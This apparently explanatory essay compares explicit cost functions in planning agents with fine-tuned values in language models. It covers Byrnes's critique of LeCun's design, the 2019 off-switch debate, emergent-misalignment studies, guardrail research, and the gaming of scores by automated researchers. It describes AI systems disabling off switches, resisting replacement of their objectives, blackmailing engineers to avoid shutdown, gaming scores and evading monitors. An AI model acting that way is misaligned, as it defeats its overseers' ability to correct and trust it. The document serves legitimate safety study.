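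Designers could make the critic pessimistic by training several critics and using the highest cost they predict. If three critics predicted costs of 1, 1.5 and 3 for the east corridor, the robot would use 3, the corridor would score 5, and the robot would take the lift. This works when the critics' predictions differ in unfamiliar situations. If the critics all learned from trials with the skilled attendant, they may all underestimate costs in the same way. Pessimism can also fail to improve safety, as it did for the two pessimistic methods that Seo and colleagues tested on stacked blocks.

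A robot could also use its policy for routine actions and plan only before risky ones. Suppose 5 per cent of 1,000 decisions are risky and planning takes 16 seconds each time, as it did for V-JEPA 2-AC. The robot would spend about 13 minutes planning, compared with nearly four and a half hours if it planned every decision. But something has to identify the risky decisions first. If that is another learned network, it can miss the same unusual cases as the policy. A fixed rule, such as planning whenever anyone is within two metres, is more dependable but covers only the dangers its designers anticipated.

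The most direct repair for Mode-1 is to check every action the policy proposes. The world model would predict the action's result, and the guardrail costs would score that result before the robot moved. This needs far less computation than planning, because the robot evaluates one action instead of the 8,000 that V-JEPA 2-AC compares. If the action fails the check, the robot can stop moving or switch to planning. With this check, a robot whose policy had learned to slow down only for gowns would no longer drive at full speed past a visitor in a coat, as long as its perception module recognised the visitor as a person.

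A check that looks one step ahead can stop an imminent collision, but it needs a longer prediction or a critic to detect that the robot is entering a corridor with a breach 30 steps away. The latent safety filter that Nakamura and colleagues tested is a check of this kind, and it relies on a learned value function to recognise when a failure is becoming unavoidable. Designers can rely less on the critic by having the robot stay slow enough to stop and keep a way out, so that most dangers come within the planner's range while the robot can still avoid them. They have no such rule for the false reassurance about the insulin, whose consequences may appear only after the patient has gone home.

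## Does the hard part simply move into the cost function?

More than half of LeCun's 2022 paper is about the world model, and only a few paragraphs are about the intrinsic cost, which determines what the agent tries to do. In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Steven Byrnes (2023) argues that those paragraphs skip the hardest part of the design. He accepts that the architecture could lead to controllable, kind machines, but only if somebody works out what code to put in the intrinsic cost. He expects an agent built from LeCun's suggestions to have reasons to escape human control.

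### Hunger, pain and curiosity

LeCun's suggested drives include rough equivalents of hunger, pain and curiosity. Byrnes thinks each gives the agent a reason to resist people, which is a case of instrumental convergence. If the hospital robot has a cost on low battery charge and predicts that the staff might not recharge it, it could sweet-talk them into doing so, or get into a position where it can recharge without asking. A cost on damage gives it a reason to limit what people can do to it, and curiosity gives it a reason to stop them from keeping it on dull work.

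Designers could delete the three terms, but Byrnes replies that an agent may need curiosity to learn at all, and that useful goals create the same problem. An agent that wants to design a better solar cell also has a reason to stay switched on. Designers could instead treat the robot well, since people who feel hunger, pain and curiosity can be good colleagues. But most people also have drives towards kindness and friendship, and Byrnes points out that someone without those drives may cooperate only as long as it benefits them.

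This shows the agent has a motive, but how much the motive matters depends on what the agent can do. A delivery robot with its own charging dock has little to gain by outwitting the nurses and probably couldn't do it. Byrnes is mainly worried about machines that could do scientific research as well as people.

### Scoring kindness

LeCun also suggests terms that would make the agent sociable and empathetic, but describes them in only a few phrases, so Byrnes had to guess how an engineer would build them. In his version, people watch video from the robot's cameras and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on five questions. A network learns to predict a weighted combination of the ratings, and engineers then freeze the network inside the intrinsic cost.

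Byrnes then imagines the agent strapping people into beds and keeping them on morphine and heroin drips until they are so delirious that they thank it for continuing. The last column of the table gives his scores for this scene. The ordinary ward is an invented comparison, and all five questions have equal weight.

| Question | Ordinary ward | Drugged ward |
|---|---|---|
| Is the robot interacting with people? | 6 | 10 |
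| Are people nearby feeling joy? | 5 | 10 |
| Is the robot in human company? | 7 | 10 |
| Is someone praising it? | 2 | 10 |
| Is someone in pain? (subtracted) | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 16 | 40 |

The drugged ward would get the highest possible score. Byrnes thinks a failure of this general kind is fairly likely, though he doesn't conclude that the agent would certainly start buying heroin.

The classifier makes no mistake here, so a more accurate one wouldn't help. The patients do seem happy and do praise the robot. But the five questions leave out whether the patients agreed to the drugs and whether this is a good way to live.

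The classifier can also be wrong. In another of Byrnes's examples, the agent discovers that it likes films of happy people because they raise its kindness score. It starts making its own films and finds that certain odd textures raise the score much further. It then has a reason to stop anyone from turning the film off.

Even if the classifier scored every situation correctly, the critic could still misjudge what a plan would eventually cost. So both networks in Byrnes's agent have to generalise out of distribution. The classifier must extend people's ratings to scenes they never rated, and the critic must extend past costs to plans nobody has tried. The agent also searches for plans with unusually low predicted costs, which are often plans that one of the networks has misjudged. Experiments on planners and critics have shown milder versions of both failures.

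Designers could penalise unfamiliar plans. Byrnes sees some promise in this but thinks the obvious methods would cripple the agent's ability to learn new things and do research. The uncertainty-aware safety filter described earlier had a similar drawback on a small scale, since it often overrode the robot's actions. Byrnes is more hopeful about reading the trained critic. If engineers could see what it favours, they could compare that with what they intended, and the agent might behave well even with an imperfect intrinsic cost.

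One reader suggested first training a network to predict video, and then training a small classifier on its representations using a modest number of labelled feelings. Byrnes replied that people would still have to supply the labels. This method would probably make the classifier more accurate, but it wouldn't change the drugged ward's score.

### Cars without brakes

LeCun had already argued about such problems in 2019, after he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador published "Don't Fear the Terminator" in Scientific American. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* (2019) reproduces the Facebook exchange that followed. In it, Stuart Russell described a robot whose only reward is for fetching coffee. If a person might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that disables the person, the best plan includes pressing the button, even if the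 robot has no survival instinct.

LeCun answered that once the coffee has arrived, the robot no longer has a reason to protect itself, and that people would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to leave out safeguards. He compared Russell's example to building cars without brakes. Zador added that attacking people is risky for a robot because they would retaliate.

A safeguard term can work, but its weight matters. Suppose a hospital robot's cost function assigns 100 to failing to deliver the insulin and 5 to disabling its off switch. If there is a 2 per cent chance that someone will switch the robot off on the way, leaving the switch alone has an expected cost of 2, so the robot does that. If a nurse becomes suspicious and the chance rises to 10 per cent, the expected cost rises to 10, and the robot disables the switch just when people are most likely to need it.

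With a weight above 100, the robot would never disable the switch to save this delivery. It might still take a route where nobody could reach the switch, since the safeguard doesn't cover that. Designers could add another term for the route, and perhaps another for talking the nurse out of using the switch. Richard Mallah, another participant, objected that there are too many such caveats to write each one into the objective.

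LeCun did not expect designers to think of everything in advance, but he thought it would be incompetent not to include a way of adding terms when unexpected behaviour appeared. His example was Facebook, which had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had later stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell replied that this proved his point, because Facebook had given the wrong objective to a system that reached billions of people. LeCun found the episode unremarkable, since people also have to close loopholes in laws and contracts.

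By the end, LeCun thought they might agree that nobody can predict all the consequences of an objective and that people must therefore be able to update it. He doubted that anyone would accidentally build a machine that was powerful enough to threaten humanity and had a bad objective nobody could change. Bengio worried that as systems become more powerful, each mistake does more damage and people have less time to notice and correct it. He suspected that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent probability of solving the problem, but that Russell would not accept the remaining risk.

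LeCun's 2022 design makes this disagreement harder to settle. In 2019, he expected machines to be easier to control than people because engineers could "directly modify their intrinsic objective function". Three years later, he wrote that the intrinsic cost must not be open to outside modification. Leventov suggested that developers may still replace it between versions. But an agent that judges plans by its current cost has a reason to avoid a replacement that would make it pursue something else. The first version would therefore need a safeguard that keeps the agent from interfering with its correction.

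LeCun also suggested in 2019 that if AI became clever enough to defeat people's attempts to set its objectives, equally powerful AI could set them instead. He compared this to a generative adversarial network, in which one network makes images and another judges them. Bengio replied that training against a fixed judge doesn't work well, because the image-making network ends up making only one kind of image. A frozen kindness classifier would be a fixed judge.

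### "Totally preventable"

LeCun was still confident in an October 2026 interview with Fortune, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). Forlini asked him about several recent incidents, including one in July when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun called them "totally preventable" and blamed poor oversight and system design. He said the agents had done exactly what people asked them to do, but their sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed".

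LeCun may be right that better sandboxes would have prevented the incidents. But if the agents did exactly what people asked, the requests left out something that mattered, which is the same complaint Russell made about Facebook. LeCun also wants to develop his own agents by trial and error in sandboxes, so he needs those sandboxes to be secure.

That same month in Seoul, he said that developing AI under proper safety standards is safer than building jets. According to 박, he thinks no AI will suddenly become powerful enough to dominate humanity because progress comes gradually and in many different fields. Much of his case depends on progress being gradual. If failures start small and the agent can't block repairs, engineers can learn from them as aircraft designers do. They may not be able to if an early failure is very large or an agent hides its failures.

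### Human kindness as evidence

Byrnes doesn't think the problem is hopeless. Human brains have innate drives that make pain unpleasant and food pleasant when we are hungry. In *New version of Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2026), he traces compassion and the desire for justice, directly or indirectly, to such drives. People are sometimes kind, so a suitable set of drives probably exists. LeCun similarly compares guardrails to the instincts that make animals care for their young.

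Byrnes calls this a decent argument but not a strong one. A person may need to grow up in a human body, in a human community and at human speed to become kind, and developers can't realistically arrange that for an AI. He therefore wants researchers to solve the problem before they build the rest of the agent. He says that if someone proposed to engineer a new intelligent species and dealt with its attitude to humans in a few sentences, the sensible response would be to stop all other work until that part was settled.

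In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), Steven Byrnes complains that researchers still neglect the question of what the reward should be. A 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning may give that question only a few paragraphs and spend the rest on how to maximise the reward. Yet a tiny change in the reward can completely alter what the agent does. A board-game program trained to lose instead of win would become just as skilled at losing. Byrnes calls LeCun's proposal "fundamentally doomed", but he gives LeCun credit for having one, since most researchers in the field don't.

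Byrnes illustrates the difficulty with two penalties, one for lying and one for getting caught lying. The two are equivalent in training, because a penalty for lying applies only when something detects the lie. If the hospital penalised its robot whenever a nurse discovered a false reassurance, the robot could lower its cost by telling fewer lies or by telling lies that nurses never discover.

LeCun's design offers a partial answer, because the robot scores its plan before it speaks. A cost based on the robot's estimate of the facts, like the one discussed earlier, could penalise a lie that no nurse would discover. But if engineers trained that cost on lies that people had caught, it might learn only the signs that usually expose a lie.

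In the companion post *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes asks what principle makes human social instincts less ruthless and whether engineers could use it in AI. He reports some progress but no solution. A comment under his 2025 post, evidently by Byrnes himself, lists obstacles to having an AI learn its objectives from people instead. One is the difficulty of working out which variables, if any, in a learned world model correspond to a human being.

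### Has moving the problem gained anything?

One reader of Byrnes's critique saw the same problems in LeCun's architecture as before, only now "on plain sight". People who say the hard part has simply moved into the cost function may mean that nothing has been gained, or that the problem is just as hard but now easier to inspect and test. LeCun thinks simple guardrails avoid most of the problem.

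Even if the hard part moves into the cost function, something is gained. Byrnes replied to the reader that in a system like LeCun's, he can assume that the world model and the critic are separate, and that engineers know where each one is, what it does and how training updates it. Each may be "a big mess of a trillion uninterpretable" numbers, but engineers can still work on one at a time. His own critique is also some evidence of a gain. He found the drugged ward problem before anybody had built the agent, by reading a few sentences of LeCun's paper and working out what the cost function they describe would reward.

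The reader objected that labels such as "critic" can mislead. The actor and the critic may each develop a partial world model, and the actor may not take the actions the critic rates highest. Even if we can locate the critic, it may not contain all of the agent's values.

### A better place to look

Ivan Vendrov is more hopeful that engineers could inspect such an agent. In *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* (2022), he argues that explicit planning makes an agent much easier to interpret because its reason for choosing an action is clear. It predicts that the action will lead to a low-cost state. If engineers could read the predicted states, they could check a plan for catastrophes before the agent acted on it. For the hospital robot, they could stop any plan in which a predicted state included a patient strapped to a bed.

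Vendrov still considers the architecture dangerous by default. Most of the agent's intelligence would go into accurate prediction, while fairly simple drives would determine what it did with those predictions. He expects its safety to depend on how the parts interact, which designers can't work out in advance. A sufficiently powerful agent might also learn how the engineers' checks work and avoid them.

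Vendrov compares the work ahead to making self-driving cars safe. Engineers can understand and debug each component of a car, but they still need huge amounts of testing to discover how the components behave together on real roads. He uses a rule of thumb from computer engineering that every extra nine of reliability costs ten times as much. Raising the hospital robot's reliability from 99 to 99.999 per cent would cost 1,000 times as much, and an operator in a hurry might not pay for it. He therefore thinks coordination and regulation would matter more if LeCun's architecture became dominant.

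His optimism about interpretation depends on each module doing only its assigned job. If engineers train the whole system together, the world model or the configurator might learn its own policies, and the predicted states would no longer fully explain the agent's choices. Another commenter thought interpretation would be extraordinarily hard even in LeCun's design, and harder still in others.

On balance, the hard part is probably easier to deal with in the cost function, at least where engineers can read the relevant states. They could run the kindness classifier on a recording of heavily sedated patients and see that it scored the recording too highly. Tests like this would let them find some mistakes before a patient suffered, provided somebody thought to test those scenes, but wouldn't give them the correct score for every other scene.

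### How far simple guardrails go

LeCun has a good case for machines with a narrow job and few possible actions. A hospital can give its delivery robot a speed limit, a minimum distance from patients and a rule against blocking fire doors without first defining human welfare. Because the robot doesn't need a kindness score, it gains nothing from drugging anyone. If it also can't open the drug cabinet, a mistake in its cost function will do limited damage.

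In a February 2026 post arguing against Bengio, reproduced in the blog entry *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026), LeCun wrote that an objective-driven system must, by construction, fulfil the goals people give it and obey its guardrails. If this works, it protects people from an agent that ignores its instructions, but it makes omissions from those instructions more serious, because the agent will faithfully pursue whatever they permit.

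A more capable agent has more ways to get around a narrow rule. An agent that runs the whole hospital could shorten waiting times by discouraging sick people from coming in, and none of the delivery robot's guardrails would penalize that. Francesca Rossi, who took part in the 2019 exchange, agreed with LeCun that nobody should build a coffee robot without constraints. She wanted the robot to understand that coffee isn't worth a human life, which requires a ranking of values as well as a list of forbidden movements.

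LeCun and Byrnes may therefore both be right, but about different machines. Simple guardrails could avoid most of the problem for a robot arm or delivery cart. But Byrnes's agent invents technology and can act in ways its designers never considered, and nobody has shown that simple guardrails would be enough for it.

### Does the critique apply to Scientist AI?

The Predictor at the centre of Bengio's design has no equivalent of hunger, pain or curiosity, so Byrnes's argument about those drives doesn't apply to it directly. In the same February post, LeCun objected that no system can do anything useful without an objective. The Predictor has a training objective, but Bengio claims that this needn't give it any preference about what happens in the world.

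Part of the difficulty returns in the guardrail, where people have to define harm and the Predictor has to estimate it. If a hospital defined harm as "a patient is in pain", the guardrail would let someone drug the whole ward. Unfamiliar situations are a problem here too, because the Predictor has to judge what counts as harm in cases unlike its data and predict whether an action would lead to it.

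However, a bad definition of harm does less damage in a guardrail than in a planner's cost function. LeCun's planner would search for the drugged ward if the ward had the lowest predicted cost. A guardrail with the same bad definition would only fail to block it, so something else would have to propose it first. This is an advantage as long as the proposals don't come from an agent that searches for whatever the guardrail will accept.

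Suppose the guardrail wrongly approves one harmful plan in 1,000, and its mistakes are independent. If an agent can submit 2,000 different versions of a harmful plan, the chance that at least one is approved is about 86 per cent. Designers could limit the number of attempts or treat repeated refusals as a warning, but they would also have to prevent the agent from practising against a copy of the guardrail.

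In the 2019 exchange with LeCun, Bengio liked Russell's idea that an AI should be uncertain about its objective and avoid actions that might hurt people. Scientist AI's guardrail can be similarly cautious by taking unlikely readings of "harm" into account, but this helps only if one of those readings covers the harm in question.

Byrnes's critique would apply much more fully if Bengio turned the Predictor into an agent, as he eventually hopes to do. In *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI* (2026), Byrnes extends his warning to any general AI that chooses its actions by reinforcement learning or by search and planning. An agent would be choosing by search if it used the Predictor to evaluate thousands of actions and took the one most likely to meet both the user's goal and a safety goal. If the safety goal required only that patients be cheerful and free of pain, drugging them could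 be the agent's best plan, even with an honest Predictor.

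## How do explicit costs compare with values trained into language models?

To choose between explicit costs and fine-tuned values, we need to know whether people can read and change the values, whether the values withstand hostile input, whether they extend sensibly to new moral situations, and whether the system is capable enough for this to matter. Researchers have tested fine-tuned values on each point, but the case for explicit moral costs is mostly argument because nobody has tested a capable agent that uses them.

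### Reading the values

An engineer can look up the penalty that LeCun's planner would assign for passing too close to a patient, but researchers can test fine-tuned values only with the questions they think to ask.

This has been a problem in research on *emergent misalignment*, where fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model behave badly on unrelated ones. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it by fine-tuning GPT-4o only on insecure computer code. The model then told users to electrocute themselves and advocated wiping out humanity. Most later studies have used no more than about fifty questions and reported a single misalignment rate.

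Domingues and colleagues built a larger test, EMERGE, with 3,202 items on eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of thirteen datasets known to cause the effect, and left out test items on the same subject as the training data. Two language models graded the answers. For each behaviour, the score is

shift = (r_after − r_before) / (1 − r_before)

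where r is the share of answers that show the behaviour. If a model deceived people in 50 per cent of its answers before fine-tuning and 70 per cent afterwards, the shift is 0.4.

The average shift ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Models trained on the same prompts with good answers hardly shifted, so the bad answers caused the shift. However, Ministral also lost nearly seven percentage points on tests of ability, and some of its bad answers may have been plain mistakes. The Qwen model may have shifted so little because the fine-tuning method applied to only part of its unusual architecture. The team ran each combination of model and dataset only once.

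The usual short test, Betley's original eight questions, missed some of these changes. Averaged over the eight models, fine-tuning on insecure code produced a misalignment rate of zero on those questions, but EMERGE found a shift of 0.18 in discrimination. Fine-tuning on one set of bad maths answers also produced a rate of zero, but EMERGE found a shift of 0.31 in deception.

Asking a model about its values doesn't settle what they are either. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about Anthropic's constitution and then asked them some questions in two forms, "what does Claude think" and "what do you think". The answers differed, and they still differed in Claude Opus 4.5.

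Explicit costs are clearly better on this test when the cost is a formula over distances or voltages, but if the cost is a frozen deception classifier, engineers would have to test it with examples too.

### Changing the values

If the hospital doubles the explicit penalty for near passes, the penalty for deception stays the same. Fine-tuning doesn't guarantee that changing one behavior will leave others unchanged. In emergent misalignment, for example, training a model on code can change what it says about violence.

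Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, put models through repeated cycles of misalignment and repair. They reproduced emergent misalignment, but found that both the misalignment and its repair depended heavily on superficial features of the data. Earlier studies had suggested that a little good data quickly repairs a misaligned model. In these experiments, most of the apparent quick recovery disappeared once the researchers controlled for answer length.

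Developers may be able to anticipate or prevent some of the damage. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity on a question before narrow fine-tuning could help predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. In *inoculation prompting*, developers add a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts, so that the model is less likely to learn it as a general habit. According to a post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, there is evidence that this can prevent emergent misalignment, but longer training sometimes weakens the effect.

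Written principles also give developers some control over what a model learns from its examples. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained two copies of a Llama model on documents explaining why an AI might prefer certain cheeses. One set of documents gave affordability as the reason, and the other gave pro-American values. Both copies then received identical fine-tuning on cheese preferences. Afterwards, the copy trained on the affordability documents preferred cheaper art and transport, while the other took more pro-American positions on politics. So developers can change a model's values by rewriting a document, though they have to retrain the model and test whether the change worked.

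*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) is the most systematic attempt to repair fine-tuned values. Anthropic staff and collaborators published it in August. They chose ten failures that public benchmarks can measure, including deception, sycophancy, reward hacking and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's training). For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open model with about two to seven billion weights. Each attempt had roughly 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and the search lasted up to 48 hours. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model, and the team rejected any method that significantly reduced the small model's general abilities.

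All ten failures became less common, but none disappeared. The improvement held on a benchmark that the agents had never seen, in models up to 4.7 times larger and, in nearly every case, in open-ended conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the gains persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a commercial model would usually undergo.

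In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the best model trained this way scored 65 per cent on an audit of the ten failures, using about 2,400 examples. The released Opus 4.8 scored 72 per cent. The result is impressive for so little data, but Sonnet 5 chose the data to raise the model's score on that audit, so the 65 per cent may overstate how well the model would do elsewhere.

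The automated researchers were themselves capable agents pursuing an explicit, written score, and some gamed it. The team confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. In others, agents copied the format of a benchmark or tried to mislead the reviewer. No reported result came from a cheating attempt. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated research could also contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, leaving everyone wrongly confident that a model is safe.

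### Hostile input

A good argument for LeCun's design is that a visitor who talks to the robot doesn't change the formula that scores its plans. But nobody has tested this argument on a capable agent. V-JEPA 2-AC and LeWorldModel have no guardrail costs for an attacker to undermine.

Fine-tuned values have known weaknesses against hostile input. Kutasov and colleagues report that Anthropic's checks during training found the Claude 4 models more susceptible to jailbreaks and to harmful instructions from the businesses using them. In a fictional scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 also behaved worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues think the model was partly setting aside the character Anthropic had trained and falling back on what it had learned from stories about AI. An attacker could presumably change the name on purpose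 to get the same effect.

The ten failures in Chen and colleagues' study include jailbreaks and *prompt injection*, where an attacker hides instructions in material the model is processing. The team scored the agents on three kinds of jailbreak (a string of odd characters, a role-play and a reworded request) so that they wouldn't defeat just one kind. Training also made the small models more resistant to attacks outside that set, but not immune.

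### New moral situations

Much of the recent evidence comes from tests in which an AI agent can do something unethical to achieve its goal or avoid being replaced. In one, the agent handles a company's email and learns that the engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed him. Kutasov and colleagues tried several ways of training Claude Sonnet 4 to avoid such misconduct, and measured the average rate of misconduct in three fictional scenarios involving blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

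| Extra training | Amount of text (tokens) | Rate of misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind, with the AI reasoning about its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Conversations advising a person who faces a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The last row is the most encouraging because those conversations were quite unlike the test. A person, not the AI, faced the dilemma, and the AI only gave advice. The model trained on them also did better on a broader audit than the models trained on material that closely resembled the test. In other experiments, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. The benefits of training on the constitution lasted through later reinforcement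 learning.

Li and colleagues found something similar in open models. They trained the models on documents explaining a set of principles, then fine-tuned them on simple conversations. Misconduct in the email scenarios fell from 68 to 5 per cent for one Qwen model and from 54 to 7 per cent for another. Fine-tuning with written-out reasoning but without the documents reduced misconduct to 48 and 14 per cent, although with enough data it matched the document-based method on the second model.

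They also compared ways of writing the principles. Models trained on five bare rules sometimes reinterpreted their own safety rules to justify harm. For one model, this happened in 20 per cent of cases with bare rules, 12 per cent when the team added detailed subrules, and 2 per cent when it explained the reasons for the rules instead. This is some evidence for Anthropic's preference for explained principles over a rulebook. It also suggests a disadvantage of explicit costs, since a planner that minimises a number does not use the reasons behind it.

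These results come from fictional scenarios, and Anthropic or researchers in its fellowship programme produced most of them. Kutasov and colleagues say they can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations they didn't test, and that their methods wouldn't stop a model from learning to exploit badly designed rewards.

Still, there is no comparable evidence for explicit costs. The closest is the learned safety filter that prevented Skittles from spilling but failed on bags of M&Ms, and preventing spills has little to do with morality. A cost function can respond to a new kind of wrong only if its designers anticipated it or a learned term generalises to it, and nobody has measured how often a learned moral term would.

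### Capability

Fine-tuned language models write software, conduct research and act on the internet, so their mistakes can do serious damage. Trained values didn't stop the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face, although preventing that kind of behaviour is one of the main purposes of such values. LeCun argues that better sandboxes would have contained the agents, and he may well be right.

No explicit moral cost has been used in a setting where it could fail like this. The planners that follow LeCun's design move cups and push blocks, and Scientist AI has no published results from a trained Predictor. Counting public failures would make explicit costs look safer, but only because nobody has used them to control anything important.

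A few successful demonstrations wouldn't do much to change this. Suppose a future version of V-JEPA 2-AC with a deception cost told no lies in 20 trials. A system that lied 14 per cent of the time would still have about a one in twenty chance of doing the same. Fine-tuned models have faced far more tests, as well as millions of users looking for weaknesses, which is partly why we know so much about their flaws.

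Developers have also been able to find failures in trained values and work on fixing them. Anthropic found in tests that Claude 4 resorted to blackmail, changed its training, and reports a blackmail rate of zero for Claude Opus 4.5 on the same tests. This result doesn't prove that the newer model is safe, but explicit moral costs haven't been tested and corrected in this way.

### Putting a written cost around a trained model

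Designers can combine the two approaches by letting a fine-tuned model propose words or actions and having a separate component check them. Companies already use guardrails that block suspicious requests or answers, and researchers are testing versions that estimate costs and look ahead.

*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) presents InferenceGuard, which uses an explicit cost to control how a language model writes an answer without changing its weights. It gives each answer a safety budget and subtracts a cost for harmful content as the text grows. Leaving out discounting, if the budget is 10 and the opening sentences cost 4, the rest must cost less than 6. The language model proposes several continuations, and the system keeps the best of those it predicts will stay within budget. When it can't score an unfinished answer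 directly, a trained critic predicts whether the budget will last.

Ji and colleagues prove that an ideal version would stay within budget with probability one if a suitable way of answering exists. The working version approximates this by searching. With Alpaca-7B, a model without safety training, it stayed within budget on 91.04 per cent of test prompts. It reached 100 per cent only with Beaver-7B-v3, which had already been safety-trained, so that result came from combining trained values with an explicit budget.

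The budget is explicit, but a learned model supplies the costs and also grades the finished answers. If this model wrongly scored a harmful answer as harmless, the answer would count as safe. Ji and colleagues left jailbreaks to future work, so we don't know how the system would do on the test where explicit costs are supposed to be strongest. One of the rival methods they tried kept its safety cost down by giving very short answers, which were safe but not much use.

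Blocking an action is not always safe either, as the hospital's late insulin shows. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces ReGuard, which replaces dangerous actions with safer ones. ReGuard defines failure with a written formula. For a simulated car, the formula gives the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge, and for a shopping agent, the money left in a $50 budget. The team used this formula to train a small language model to predict whether an action will make failure unavoidable and to choose a better action.

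In the driving test, ReGuard reached the goal safely in 77.3 per cent of runs, compared with 39.5 per cent for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and no special training, and 85.2 per cent for a controller with perfect information. ReGuard also raised the success rates of other language models it supervised, while a guardrail that could only stop the car did not. On eight shopping problems, ReGuard and GPT-4o each solved seven.

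ReGuard's monitor was overconfident and caught only 56 per cent of the actions from which ReGuard would fail to recover. Pandya and colleagues also needed a simulator that reliably reported every failure, and the guardrail must be retrained if the definition of safety changes.

In another experiment, ReGuard advised a simulated driver who listened only to advice that seemed especially urgent. With its help, the driver's failure rate fell from 67.8 to 57.1 per cent. It had learned to stress the danger and put its instructions in capital letters. That is reasonable when there is a real obstacle, but the formula counts only collisions and leaving the road, so it would not penalize a false alarm that kept the car safe. A hospital robot with a similar guardrail might learn to frighten patients so that they move out of its way.

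*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a position paper with no experiments, proposes using several guardrails together. One would check whether a robot's plan makes sense and suits the people around it, and another would check each movement before it reached the motors. The main model would not be able to bypass them.

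In their example, a robot carries a hot pan as a child walks towards its path. A simple rule against hot objects near children might make the robot freeze with the pan in its hand. With coordinated gates, it would keep a metre away from the child instead of the usual 30 centimetres, slow down, and put the pan down farther away. The physical gate could use an explicit distance formula, while a language model could help judge whether the plan was appropriate.

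Kim and colleagues warn that a guardrail built on a language model may share training data, and therefore blind spots, with the model it supervises. Suppose an agent proposes a harmful action once in 100 decisions, and its guardrail misses 1 per cent of harmful actions. If the failures are independent, one harmful action gets through in every 10,000 decisions. If shared blind spots make the guardrail miss half of this agent's harmful actions, one gets through in every 200. A laser rangefinder is unlikely to share a language model's mistakes about where a patient is standing, but the hospital has no comparable instrument for detecting deception.
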